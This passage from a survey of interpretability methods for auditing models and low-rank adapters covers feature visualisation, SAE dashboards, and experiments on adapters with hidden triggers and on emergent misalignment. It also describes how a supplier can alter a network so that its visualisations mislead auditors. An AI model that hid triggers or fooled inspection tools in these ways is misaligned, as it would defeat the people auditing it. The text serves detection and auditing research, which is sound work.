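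They also searched for the triggers by measuring how closely each vocabulary token's activation matched the directions that the changed matrices had learned to respond to. The trigger ranked first or second when the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data, but it ranked just as high in the controls, where it had no effect on the answers. The only way to tell whether a candidate word affects the answers is to put it into a prompt and see what the model does.

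Text written to activate a direction can also fail to reveal information that the network uses. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained rank-1 adapters to produce certain phrases after a trigger, either an ordinary word such as "Norway" or a three-digit code. They then gave the adapters' directions to a language model trained to write text that activates a given direction. For the direction that an adapter reads, 69% of the texts named the trigger when it was a word, using whichever sign of the direction worked better, but none did when it was a code. The adapters responded to their own codes on 95% of test prompts and to other codes on 0.1%, so they were certainly using information that the texts did not reveal.

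## What do synthetic images and top-activating examples say about a single unit?

A unit can be a neuron, a channel of an image network or an SAE feature. Its activation on an input is one number, so researchers often describe a unit by the inputs that make this number largest. They can search a dataset for such inputs or, for image networks, generate a synthetic image. People who see these examples can predict fairly well which of two very different images will activate the unit. They learn much less from the examples about moderate activations, and nothing about how the unit affects the output.

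### Computing an image from noise

Training a network changes its weights to suit the inputs. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the input instead. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, applied it to GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each of its filters produces a grid of activations, called a channel, and they usually visualised a whole channel at once. The method looks for the image x that maximises

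average over T of a(T(x)) − λ · R(x),

where a is the unit's activation (for a channel, the average over its grid), T is a small random shift, rotation or change of scale, R is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The search starts from random noise. At each step, the program computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change every pixel to raise the total fastest, and moves the image slightly that way. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 steps per image.

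T and R are forms of regularisation. Without them, the search finds fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels reduces this noise but also discourages real edges. Researchers can also shift the image by up to 16 pixels and rotate it by up to five degrees before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after small changes can develop. Restricting the search to images that a second network considers realistic gives the most lifelike pictures, but a viewer can't tell which details come from the unit and which from the second network.

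Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert claimed that the main advantage of optimisation over searching a dataset is that it separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it. The top photographs for a unit that responds to dog leads would be full of dogs, while the synthetic image should contain only leads. The main drawback is that optimisation usually gives a single, extreme example. One neuron's image showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues generated several images at once and optimised them to differ, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responds mostly to the texture of fur. Its top photographs, which included a spoon with a similar colour and texture, supported this. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars.

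Four months later, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) used the synthetic images as icons in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Their "semantic dictionary" lists the neurons that are most active on a photograph and shows each one's image instead of its index number. For a photograph of a labrador, the icons might show a floppy ear, a snout and fur. They preferred images to words because GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that differ slightly, for example in droopiness. They acknowledged that the display assumes a neuron means much the same thing on every input and that its image shows this meaning accurately. They had checked this for many neurons in GoogLeNet, but found many others without a clear meaning.

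### Images that do not match the unit's normal behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone who can alter a network can make its synthetic images almost arbitrary. They altered Inception V1 to swap the images for its output units, which lowered its accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another version, they made one unit's image the Mona Lisa. In ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same image without changing the network's accuracy. These alterations are possible because synthetic images differ so much from photographs that a network can respond to the two in unrelated ways.

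An auditor who receives a network from somebody else therefore can't rely on feature visualisation alone. Top-activating photographs are not a safe substitute, since Geirhos and colleagues cite work in which Nanfack and others manipulate those too.

They also tested an unaltered Inception V1. If the synthetic image for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as a photograph of a cat. They chose ten classes at random, made ten synthetic images for each, and measured the rank correlation between the activations for these images and for photographs of the same class. They then rescaled the results so that 1 is the similarity of two photographs from the same class and 0 is the similarity of photographs from different classes. The synthetic images scored around 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only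 in the last third.

Unfamiliarity alone probably does not account for this. Except in the last few layers, photographs of objects absent from the training classes were still processed more like others of their own kind than synthetic images were like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That is fair as a claim about the route through the network, but it is less clear that the synthetic images misrepresent what the unit prefers, because an image could contain the right object and still activate unusual units in earlier layers. The test also covered only output units, whose meaning was already known.

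### What a maximum can reveal about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from such images. They treat a unit as a function f that turns an image into an activation between 0 and 1. A viewer sees the exact images that give the lowest and highest activations, along with those two values, and then has to predict f on some other image.

Two units that respond to a one-pixel image show the difficulty. Unit A's activation stays at 0 until the pixel's brightness reaches 0.5, then rises steadily to 1 at full brightness. Unit B's activation rises steadily from 0 to 1 as brightness increases to 0.5, then stays at 1. Both have a minimum at brightness 0 and a maximum at brightness 1, so a visualisation can be identical for the two. But at a brightness of 0.5, A's activation is 0 and B's is 1. A guess halfway between the minimum and maximum activation is never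 wrong by more than half the range, and by the theorem, no other way of reading the images can guarantee a smaller error.

Whether the limit applies depends on what the viewer already knows about the unit.

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can the images guarantee a correct prediction of its activation? | Can they guarantee whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a trained neural network | No | No |
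| It is made of linear pieces, or never falls as the inputs rise | No | No |
| It is convex (curves only upwards) | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low enough |
| It is linear in several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear in one input, or constant | Yes | Yes |

The result for several inputs depends on pixels having a limited range. If pixels could take any value, the best image would be proportional to the unit's weights and would reveal them. An auditor of a linear probe doesn't need to synthesise an input to find the probe's direction, because the weights already give it. But the host model maps text to activations nonlinearly, so knowing the direction isn't enough to tell which texts activate the probe.

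The theorem covers the worst case. For every unit, there is another with the same synthetic images but different behaviour. Training may rarely produce such misleading pairs, though Geirhos and colleagues say that nobody knows how often it does. The argument also applies to top-activating examples, because two functions can share their ten highest points and differ everywhere else.

Networks with more structure might escape the limit, for example if their design forces activations to change slowly or nearly linearly. A little evidence suggests this would help. Across 84 units of Inception V1, people interpreted a unit better when the gradient changed direction less over the first few steps of the search (a rank correlation of −0.36). A second measure of linearity, based on the whole search, was almost uncorrelated with how well people interpreted the units.

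### Synthetic images against photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) measured how useful the images are to people. Participants saw examples that activated a channel of Inception V1 strongly and others that activated it weakly, then had to choose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

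| Examples shown | Accuracy with synthetic images | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly and weakly activating examples | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| One strongly activating example | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

Participants were also more confident with photographs, and when they were right they answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. Both experiments were small, with 10 participants in the first and 23 in the second, but the second repeated the main finding. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels the researchers had picked as easy to interpret were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

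These results are good evidence that synthetic images carry information, which the theorem allows for particular units and viewers. But they are close to the best case, because Borowski and colleagues took both new photographs from the extremes of the channel's activation range to find an upper bound on performance. An auditor also needs to know about ordinary inputs, and viewers who are 92% accurate on extreme pairs could be much less accurate in the middle of the range.

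In a 2021 follow-up, *How Well Do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested the claim that optimisation isolates what causes a unit to activate. They asked people which part of a photograph mattered more to a unit, and found no evidence that synthetic images helped more than simple alternatives such as photographs. This counts against the main advantage that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had claimed for optimisation.

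### How a feature dashboard is built

Gradients can't adjust text in the same way, because a token is either one word or another and cannot change slightly. Language-model researchers therefore rely mostly on examples from a dataset, although a model can also write texts meant to activate a feature. They usually collect the results for each SAE feature on one page, called a dashboard, which has four main parts:

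- Top examples: a program runs the host and the SAE over millions of tokens, records the feature's activation at each one, and keeps the passages with the highest values. Shading shows which tokens activated the feature.
- A histogram: this counts how often the feature takes each value, usually leaving out zeros, beside the share of tokens on which it is active at all.
- Promoted words: the program multiplies the feature's output direction by the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does, and lists the words whose scores rise or fall most.
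- An automatic label: a language model reads some of the top examples and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".

The top examples are a tiny fraction of the activations in the histogram. If a feature is active on 10,000 tokens and the dashboard shows 20 passages, the viewer sees about 0.2% of its activations, all from the top of the range.

The promoted words are computed from the weights alone and show only the feature's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes some features near the end of Gemma 2 2B that point partly along directions the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. Their activation patterns are hard to interpret, and the words they promote are mostly rare tokens that the model barely learned. Yet some of them affect the spread of the model's output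 probabilities much more than randomly chosen features do. An auditor who dismissed these features because their dashboards looked meaningless would miss this effect.

Neuronpedia, the website that also offers HeadVis, publishes dashboards for SAE features in many open models. Visitors can search the labels, type in their own text to see where a feature is active, and steer a model with a feature. Typing in new text is particularly useful because readers can look for counterexamples instead of only studying the passages the program selected.

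A second language model often scores the label. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) describe three ways to do this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In detection, the model reads the label and decides which passages contain tokens that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the feature. In simulation, it predicts the activations themselves, and the score is their correlation with the real ones. Simulation takes the most computation, so researchers mostly use the other two.

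A poor label can get a high detection score because the test usually contains equal numbers of active and inactive passages. Suppose a label scores 0.90 by correctly classifying about 90% of each kind, and the feature is active in one in a thousand passages of ordinary text. In that text, the label would wrongly flag about 100 passages for every one it flagged correctly. A label that correctly classified all inactive passages and 80% of active ones would also score 0.90, but nearly all its flags would be correct.

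### One direction, several meanings

Top-activating examples can mislead even a careful reader if they all come from one dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They looked up the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons and other directions in BERT's activation space, using several datasets, including Wikipedia and a collection of books. The top sentences for a direction often had an obvious theme within one dataset but a different, equally obvious theme in another.

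They give two reasons. Each dataset contains only a narrow range of possible English sentences, and BERT puts similar sentences close together. Suppose a dataset's sentences form 50 clusters, one of them about song titles. If that cluster lies furthest along some direction, all the top examples will be about songs, even if the direction has no general connection with music. In a dataset without songs, another cluster will be furthest along, and the direction will seem to mean something else. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had noticed something similar in image networks, where random directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than neurons did.

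The examples correctly show that the direction responds to song titles in the first dataset, but it would be a mistake to assume that it has this meaning everywhere. The choice of dataset matters most to an auditor when a module has a rare trigger. If the trigger never appears in the text that the dashboard uses, the module's direction will still have top examples, and they may well share a harmless theme.

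### Dashboards for networks that have learned nothing

Making a dashboard for a network with nothing to explain is a good way to test how much a convincing dashboard proves. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote and tested labels for 100 features from each SAE.

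For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for small models. In a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores were near chance. This suggests that an SAE can learn a feature for "cat" from a random network because the network scrambles the same token in a similar way each time. The label "the word 'cat'" is then accurate and easy to test.

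Average label scores could not distinguish the trained models from the random ones, but the models' features did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features there respond to more abstract properties. In random models, most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The dashboards therefore probably showed correctly what the features responded to, but they were not evidence that the network had learned anything.

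*SAEBench* (2025) repeated the comparison with tests that use known labels, such as whether a few SAE features are enough to identify the topic of a text. On most of these tests, SAEs from the trained Pythia-1B did much better than those from its random version, but the random version did better on one test of whether removing a concept's features leaves other concepts alone. Part of the trained model's lead comes from its activations, since a probe on the full residual stream reached 94% accuracy in the trained model and 84% in the random one. A comment on the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several interpretability researchers accepted the result of Heap and colleagues but attributed part of it to the labelling procedure. Both replies indicate that random baselines are stronger evidence against the average label score than against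 SAEs.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) shows that some methods pass a test of this kind. Its method looks for features in small groups of a model's raw dimensions, without an SAE. None of the 175 features tested reached the paper's threshold in random versions of two models, but 11 did in a random version of a third, Mistral 7B. An open-ended search of the three random models found only one candidate, and the words that activated it, such as "widely", "itched" and "installed", had nothing in common.

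### Random dictionaries

The host can also be a normal trained model while the dictionary is partly random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some parts frozen at their random starting values. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds when the SAE rebuilds the activation vector. They tested three versions:

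- Frozen decoder: the directions are random, and the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
- Frozen encoder: the patterns each feature responds to are random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The most striking result is the average label score, which was 0.88 for the soft-frozen SAE and 0.90 for a fully trained one. The frozen directions also did well on other tests. When the researchers used the single best feature to identify a concept such as sentiment, the frozen-decoder and fully trained SAEs both scored 0.70 at one setting, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by luck.

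These results are less damaging to dashboards than they appear from the headline figures. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a target orthogonal to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, the best of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.1 to a given target. The soft-frozen directions could therefore learn a lot. The encoder was also free to learn, and it determines the top examples used to produce the labels.

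The frozen encoder is the fairest test of whether random activation patterns look meaningful, and only about 30% of its features had label scores above 0.7. An auditor who browsed such an SAE and kept the best dashboards would still soon have a collection of convincing ones. Korznikov and colleagues show examples from the partly frozen SAEs with labels such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

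A separate experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four kinds of SAE found only 7 to 9% of the true directions, although these SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation. The fourth found 43%. The missed directions were mostly rare. If this carries over to real models, a complete set of dashboards could still leave out the rare behaviour that an auditor most wants to find.

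Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Several papers propose also retraining the SAE from a different random start to see which features recur. This check catches a failure that label scores miss. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights can get high label scores, but their features do not recur from one run to the next.

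Many features of trained models fail this check too. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features recurred when the SAE could use 64 features at a time, 56% at 128, and almost none at 256. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that SAEs trained with limited computing power can seem to have finished learning to reconstruct activations even though their directions match between runs hardly better than random ones would. A feature that does not recur may still respond to exactly what its dashboard shows, but the auditor should not treat it as one of the model's own parts, because another run would have divided the same activations differently.

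### Testing a description

The easiest way to improve a dashboard is to show examples from the whole range of activations. It can show a few passages from each tenth of the range instead of the top 20, along with passages that resemble the top examples but do not activate the unit. This is easy with real data, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert noted, while optimisation gives only the extremes. If the top passages are all about DNA and the middle ones are about passwords, the label "DNA sequences" is wrong or incomplete. Drawing the passages from several datasets also guards against the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found.

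The auditor should also test a description by using it to predict the unit's response to new passages, without having seen the activations. Some of these passages should activate the unit moderately, and a realistic share should not activate it at all, unlike the pairs that Borowski and colleagues used. If 100 predictions in a row are correct, the error rate on text of that kind is probably below 3%. Running the same procedure on random directions in the same host would show how high a score is possible without a meaningful unit, and this control takes little work for a rank-1 adapter.

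Both of these steps show only what the unit responds to, so the auditor also needs a causal test. Korznikov and colleagues ran one such test, in which editing the SAE features for "Paris" should make the model place the city in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Fully trained SAEs scored about 0.73, SAEs with frozen random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, and soft-frozen SAEs scored at least as high as the fully trained ones. A successful edit therefore shows that changing those features changes the answer, but not that the SAE has found the units the model uses. This limitation matters less for an auxiliary module, because the direction to test comes from the module's own weights rather than from a dictionary that might differ between training runs.

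## Can a low-rank adapter be understood by looking at its activations?

An auditor could treat the *r* numbers that a low-rank adapter passes from matrix A to matrix B as units, draw them as a heat map with a row for each unit and a column for each token, and list the passages that activate each unit most. This display depends on an arbitrary choice of units unless the adapter has rank 1. The activations of a rank-1 adapter can show fairly well what it responds to, but they reveal much less about how it affects the host model. To find that out, researchers have had to switch off parts of the adapter or compare the adapted model with the original.

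### Why the units are arbitrary above rank 1

Take any invertible matrix M with *r* rows and *r* columns. Because M⁻¹M is the identity matrix, which changes nothing,

BAx = B(M⁻¹M)Ax = (BM⁻¹)(MA)x.

An adapter with the matrices MA and BM⁻¹ therefore gives the same output as the original on every input, but its units have the values MAx instead of Ax. Masiak and colleagues point out that M can reorder, rotate, rescale or shear the units.

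The smallest example has two units. Let A and B both be the 2×2 identity matrix, and let M = [[1, 1], [1, −1]], so M⁻¹ is half of M. Suppose the input (1, 0) stands for medical text and (0, 1) for legal text.

| Input | Units in the original adapter | Units after mixing by M | Output of both adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Legal, (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |

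On a heat map of the original adapter, each kind of text activates a different unit, and an auditor would label the units "medicine" and "law". After mixing, unit 1 responds equally to both kinds of text, so the same auditor would call it polysemantic, even though the adapter's behaviour hasn't changed.

Ablating single units has the same problem. In the original, setting unit 1 to zero removes the output for medical text and does not change the output for legal text. In the mixed version, it damages both outputs, changing the medical one from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5) and the legal one from (0, 1) to (−0.5, 0.5). The supplier of an adapter could also choose M after training to make the units look as tidy or as confusing as the matrices allow, and no test of the model's answers would reveal it.

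M and M⁻¹ cancel in a plain adapter because there is nothing between A and B. Ordinary neurons do not have this freedom, because in an MLP the two matrices would be on opposite sides of a nonlinear function and would no longer cancel. One can also add a nonlinearity between A and B, as Masiak and colleagues do in their TopKLoRA adapters.

Some displays remain useful despite the mixing. The product BA is the same in every version, so an auditor can plot the vector BAx, or calculate a standard set of units from BA. A scatter plot of a rank-2 adapter's two numbers also keeps much of its meaning. Mixing can stretch, tilt or flip the pattern of points, but if a straight line separates two groups of texts in one version, a straight line will separate them in every other version. A linear probe trained on the units would also do equally well on any version. However, the auditor has to give up labels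 on individual rows of a heat map.

### What rank 1 fixes

When *r* is 1, M is a single non-zero number that multiplies the unit's value on every token by the same amount, while B shrinks or grows to compensate. If the unit responds three times as strongly to "Wait" as to "Hmm", it does so in every version. The directions that the adapter reads and writes are therefore fixed, except for scale and sign.

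The sign still matters to someone reading a dashboard. Multiplying the activations by −1 swaps the most positive and most negative examples. A list of only the highest values may therefore show just half of what the unit responds to, and which half it shows is arbitrary.

A fixed direction can still be hard to interpret. Masiak and colleagues argue that a rank-1 adapter is polysemantic by construction, because one direction has to represent everything the model learned in fine-tuning. That seems too strong for an adapter trained on one simple habit, or when what the model learned is spread across adapters on hundreds of matrices. But it is a good reason to expect a polysemantic adapter when the training data are varied and only one matrix has an adapter.

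The unit's label can also mislead because the reading and writing directions are separate vectors that can be unrelated. For example, an adapter could respond to the word "contract" and add a vector that makes the host more likely to refuse. Its top-activating examples would all be about contracts and would not reveal the effect on refusals, because the examples depend on A, while the effect depends on B and the rest of the host.

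### An adapter that teaches a model to reason

Ward and colleagues provide the most detailed study of a rank-1 adapter's activations. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, as the host and trained it on 1,000 long worked solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They put a rank-1 adapter on three MLP matrices and four attention matrices in each of 64 layers, giving 192 MLP units and 256 attention units, or 448 in total. The adapter has less than 0.03% as many parameters as the host. The table compares the adapted model's scores with those of the host before training and after retraining all its weights on the same data.

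| Test | Host | With rank-1 adapter | All weights retrained | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 correct answers out of 30, so the lowest recovery figure is based on very few problems. Overall, though, a change small enough to draw in full clearly accounts for most of the improvement from this training.

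To interpret the units, Ward and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-5 mini, the 64 passages that activated each one most. The model described each unit in up to ten words and classified it as having one clear meaning, being broad but consistent, or being polysemantic. It classified 22% of the units as having one clear meaning. For comparison, the researchers applied the same procedure to the first 60 neurons of each MLP in the original host, and about the same share had a clear meaning. Compared with these neurons, more of the adapter's units responded to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases that organise an argument.

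Ward and colleagues then trained an SAE on all 448 numbers at once, with about 16 features active per token. Each feature can combine units from several layers, so something the adapter does across many units can appear as one feature. After they removed features that were never active, about 2,000 remained. The language model classified 62% of these as having a clear meaning and another 22% as broad but consistent.

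The gap between 22% and 62% is better evidence than either number alone, since the same judge produced both. But the judge wrote and graded each description in one step, using only the strongest examples, and did not have to predict how the unit would respond to new text. Heap and colleagues found with random networks that an SAE can get good labels from activations that reflect little learning. A useful control would be an SAE trained on 448 random directions from the same matrices of the host. Ward and colleagues themselves suspect that automatic labels often miss a feature's true role.

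Even with rank-1 adapters, the SAE depends slightly on the scale of each of the 448 units, which is arbitrary. Multiplying one unit by 10 and dividing its writing vector by 10 leaves the adapter's behaviour unchanged. But an SAE trained on the raw values would then weight errors in that unit 100 times as heavily, and might learn different features. Rescaling every unit to the same typical size before training avoids this.

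The ablations give more direct evidence of which parts of the adapter matter. Ward and colleagues switched off one unit at a time and measured the KL divergence between the outputs with and without it, which is 0 when the next-token probabilities are unchanged and grows as they differ more. Layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the largest effects. Among the seven kinds of matrix, the MLP's gate matrix, which controls how much of each neuron's signal passes on, had the largest average effect. KL divergence rises with any change in the output, including changes of style, so the researchers repeated the three tests with large parts of the adapter switched off.

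The adapter still improved on the host model without its attention units, though by less. When only the attention units were active, the model did worse than the original host on one test and poorly on the other two. These units had been trained alongside active MLP units, so the effects of the adapter's parts should not be added up as though they were independent.

Steering was meant to connect the labels to the model's behaviour, but the results were inconclusive. At the very high strengths needed to see any effect, the model kept going back over its work, often writing "Wait". The adapter may work through many small changes at once, each of which does almost nothing alone, or the labels may describe when the units are active and not what they cause. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and steering this strong puts the model in a state it would not normally reach.

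### Adapters that make a model misbehave

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. This effect, which they called emergent misalignment, is a concern for anyone auditing an adapter because the harm appears outside the subject of the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turner, Soligo and colleagues reduced the effect to a very small case later in 2025, producing it with rank-1 adapters trained on narrow datasets such as bad medical and risky financial advice. They reported that the model changed sharply from aligned to misaligned during training.

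An adapter like this is about as easy to visualise as a trained module can be. Turner and colleagues linked the start of the misbehaviour to a sudden rotation of the writing vector. If that were a reliable sign, an auditor with access to the training checkpoints could look for it on a line graph.

The graph compares the vector at one training step with the vector five steps earlier and five steps later. It plots the cosine similarity between the two differences,

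cos(v_t−5 − v_t, v_t+5 − v_t).

If the vector is moving in a straight line, the differences point in opposite directions and the value is −1. If it moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), the differences from the middle point are (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives 0. A complete reversal gives +1, so a sudden turn appears as a spike.

Rao and colleagues trained adapters on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At regular intervals they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another language model judge the answers. The model became misaligned, as in the earlier work. With a rank-1 adapter, the curve also spiked around step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not coincide with the change in behaviour. In later phases, the curve rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

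Masiak and colleagues also cite a simpler control from a 2026 workshop paper by Isayama and colleagues, who found the same rotation when they trained on benign data. B starts at zero and has no direction, so some rotation early in training may just be the output direction of a rank-1 adapter forming. Whatever the cause, an auditor who saw the spike would have no reason to suspect misalignment in particular.

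Rao and colleagues nearly drew a wrong conclusion from the model's behaviour as well, because their safe answers were much longer than their risky ones. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to realign the model, which then resisted further risky advice. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. A direction that appears during such training might partly represent answer length, but someone looking at its top-activating examples could easily label it "safe advice".

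Researchers disagree about whether different misaligned models share a direction that an auditor could look for. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that differently trained models converge on similar representations of misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found no general direction that transfers between them. They did find that the trained model's answers were more harmful when the test prompt was closer to the centre of the training data in the original host's activations. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Using this distance to predict misbehaviour in an audit requires the training data, which an auditor may not have.

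Training on the same narrow data can also produce different solutions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) shows that a model can learn to misbehave in the narrow domain alone if training includes a KL penalty, which limits changes to its output probabilities. Without the penalty, training tends towards general misalignment, which fits the data better and is more robust to disturbances. Two adapters could therefore make a model give equally bad medical advice, while only one of them affects its answers on other subjects. Examples of medical text that activate the adapters would not show which one does.

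An adapter's rank seems to affect which solution a model learns. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), broad misalignment fell almost to zero as the rank rose from 1 to 8, 32 and 64, although the trained habit of writing insecure code became more common. Some researchers use rank-1 adapters because they are easy to inspect, but these adapters may misbehave in ways that larger ones trained on the same data do not. The pattern is probably not universal, since Rao and colleagues still got broad misalignment from rank-32 adapters on all the usual matrices when they trained on financial advice instead of code.

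### Using an SAE made for the host

Anyone auditing an adapter on a popular open model can download an SAE already trained on the host model. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) tested whether such an SAE can describe what an adapter adds. The adapters had ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32, changed only the attention matrices of Google's Gemma 2 9B, and were trained on 10,000 ordinary instructions and answers. At each of six layers, Prasanth K subtracted the host's residual stream from the adapted model's and ran the difference through the public SAE for that layer.

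The score is the length of the error divided by the length of the difference, so an SAE that always returned zero would score 1. The public SAEs scored between 1.13 and 2.46, worse than returning zero in all 24 combinations of rank and layer. Prasanth K then trained new SAEs on the differences themselves. On text that neither the adapters nor the SAEs had seen in training, these scored between 0.34 and 0.65, an improvement of 46 to 86%. An SAE that scores 0.65 still misses about 40% of the difference's squared length.

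The result is a good reason not to feed a difference to an SAE made for whole activations. It is weaker evidence that the adapter uses directions missing from the host's SAE, because such an SAE adds a constant vector to every reconstruction, even when no feature is active. At layer 5, the differences had an average length of about 20. If the constant had a length of 50, the error on such a difference with no active features would be at least 30, and the score at least 1.5, whatever the difference's direction. A fairer comparison runs the host's and the adapted model's activations through the SAE separately and then compares the features, so that the constant cancels.

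Prasanth K also compared the directions in the two kinds of SAE. For each feature of a new SAE, the closest feature in the public one had an average cosine similarity of about 0.071. The typical feature was hardly closer to the host's features than a random direction would be, since the best match among 16,384 random directions in Gemma's 3,584 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.067. Prasanth K describes the result as slightly above a chance level of roughly zero, but that level doesn't account for picking the closest of many features. One possible reason for the low similarity is that the adapter introduces new directions. Another is that many of the new SAE's 16,384 features were never active in training and stayed close to their random starting directions.

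Prasanth K's adapter experiments were also limited to one random seed and one dataset. The adapted models gave the same answers as the host on the test prompts, so nobody could check whether any feature mattered to the model's behaviour. Prasanth K also did not compare two SAEs trained separately on the host, which might differ considerably too.

By layer 38, the differences also include everything the host has done with the altered vectors in earlier layers. Prasanth K equates the differences with BAx, up to a scaling factor, which leaves out the host's contribution. That contribution is why they can spread across all of the residual stream's dimensions even though each adapter has a low rank. An SAE trained on the differences describes the combined effect of adapter and host, which is often what an auditor wants to know. To describe the adapter alone, the auditor would have to record BAx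 at each matrix.

Other work suggests that existing features can reveal much about fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) used SAEs to compare a model's activations before and after training. It found several features for misaligned personas, including a "toxic persona" feature that most strongly controls emergent misalignment and can predict whether a model will show it. Li and colleagues dispute this interpretation because they find that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona. This dispute matters less to an auditor than the feature's ability to predict misalignment.

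Natural-language autoencoders, which learn by rebuilding activations from their own descriptions, can also work on fine-tuned versions of their host. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders for four hosts on lightly fine-tuned versions of those hosts. The rebuilding became noticeably worse only for the largest host, which has 70 billion parameters. The method first rescales every vector to the same length, so it avoids the problem that small differences caused for Prasanth K's public SAEs. A tool made for the host may therefore miss less of an adapter than the scores above 1 suggest, if the auditor gives it inputs it can handle.

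### Differences on unrelated text

An auditor can easily run the same text with the adapter on and off and subtract one set of activations from the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that the difference can reveal the subject of narrow training, even on unrelated text.

The researchers ran 10,000 samples of web text through a fine-tuned model and its original, then averaged the differences between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens to get five vectors. They applied the logit lens to these vectors and also used Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and records the word it produces. They also added the vectors to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions. A model trained on false facts about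 baking cakes produced words such as "culinary". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with the vectors added, it began writing about cake recipes.

The test covered 33 models fine-tuned from seven hosts of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some were emergently misaligned, and others had been trained to give hints about a word without revealing it. One had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. At the most informative of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 words were relevant to the training, depending on the host and the kind of training.

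To test whether the readings were useful, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained for. A second language model, which was given the correct answer, graded the agent's description from 1 to 5.

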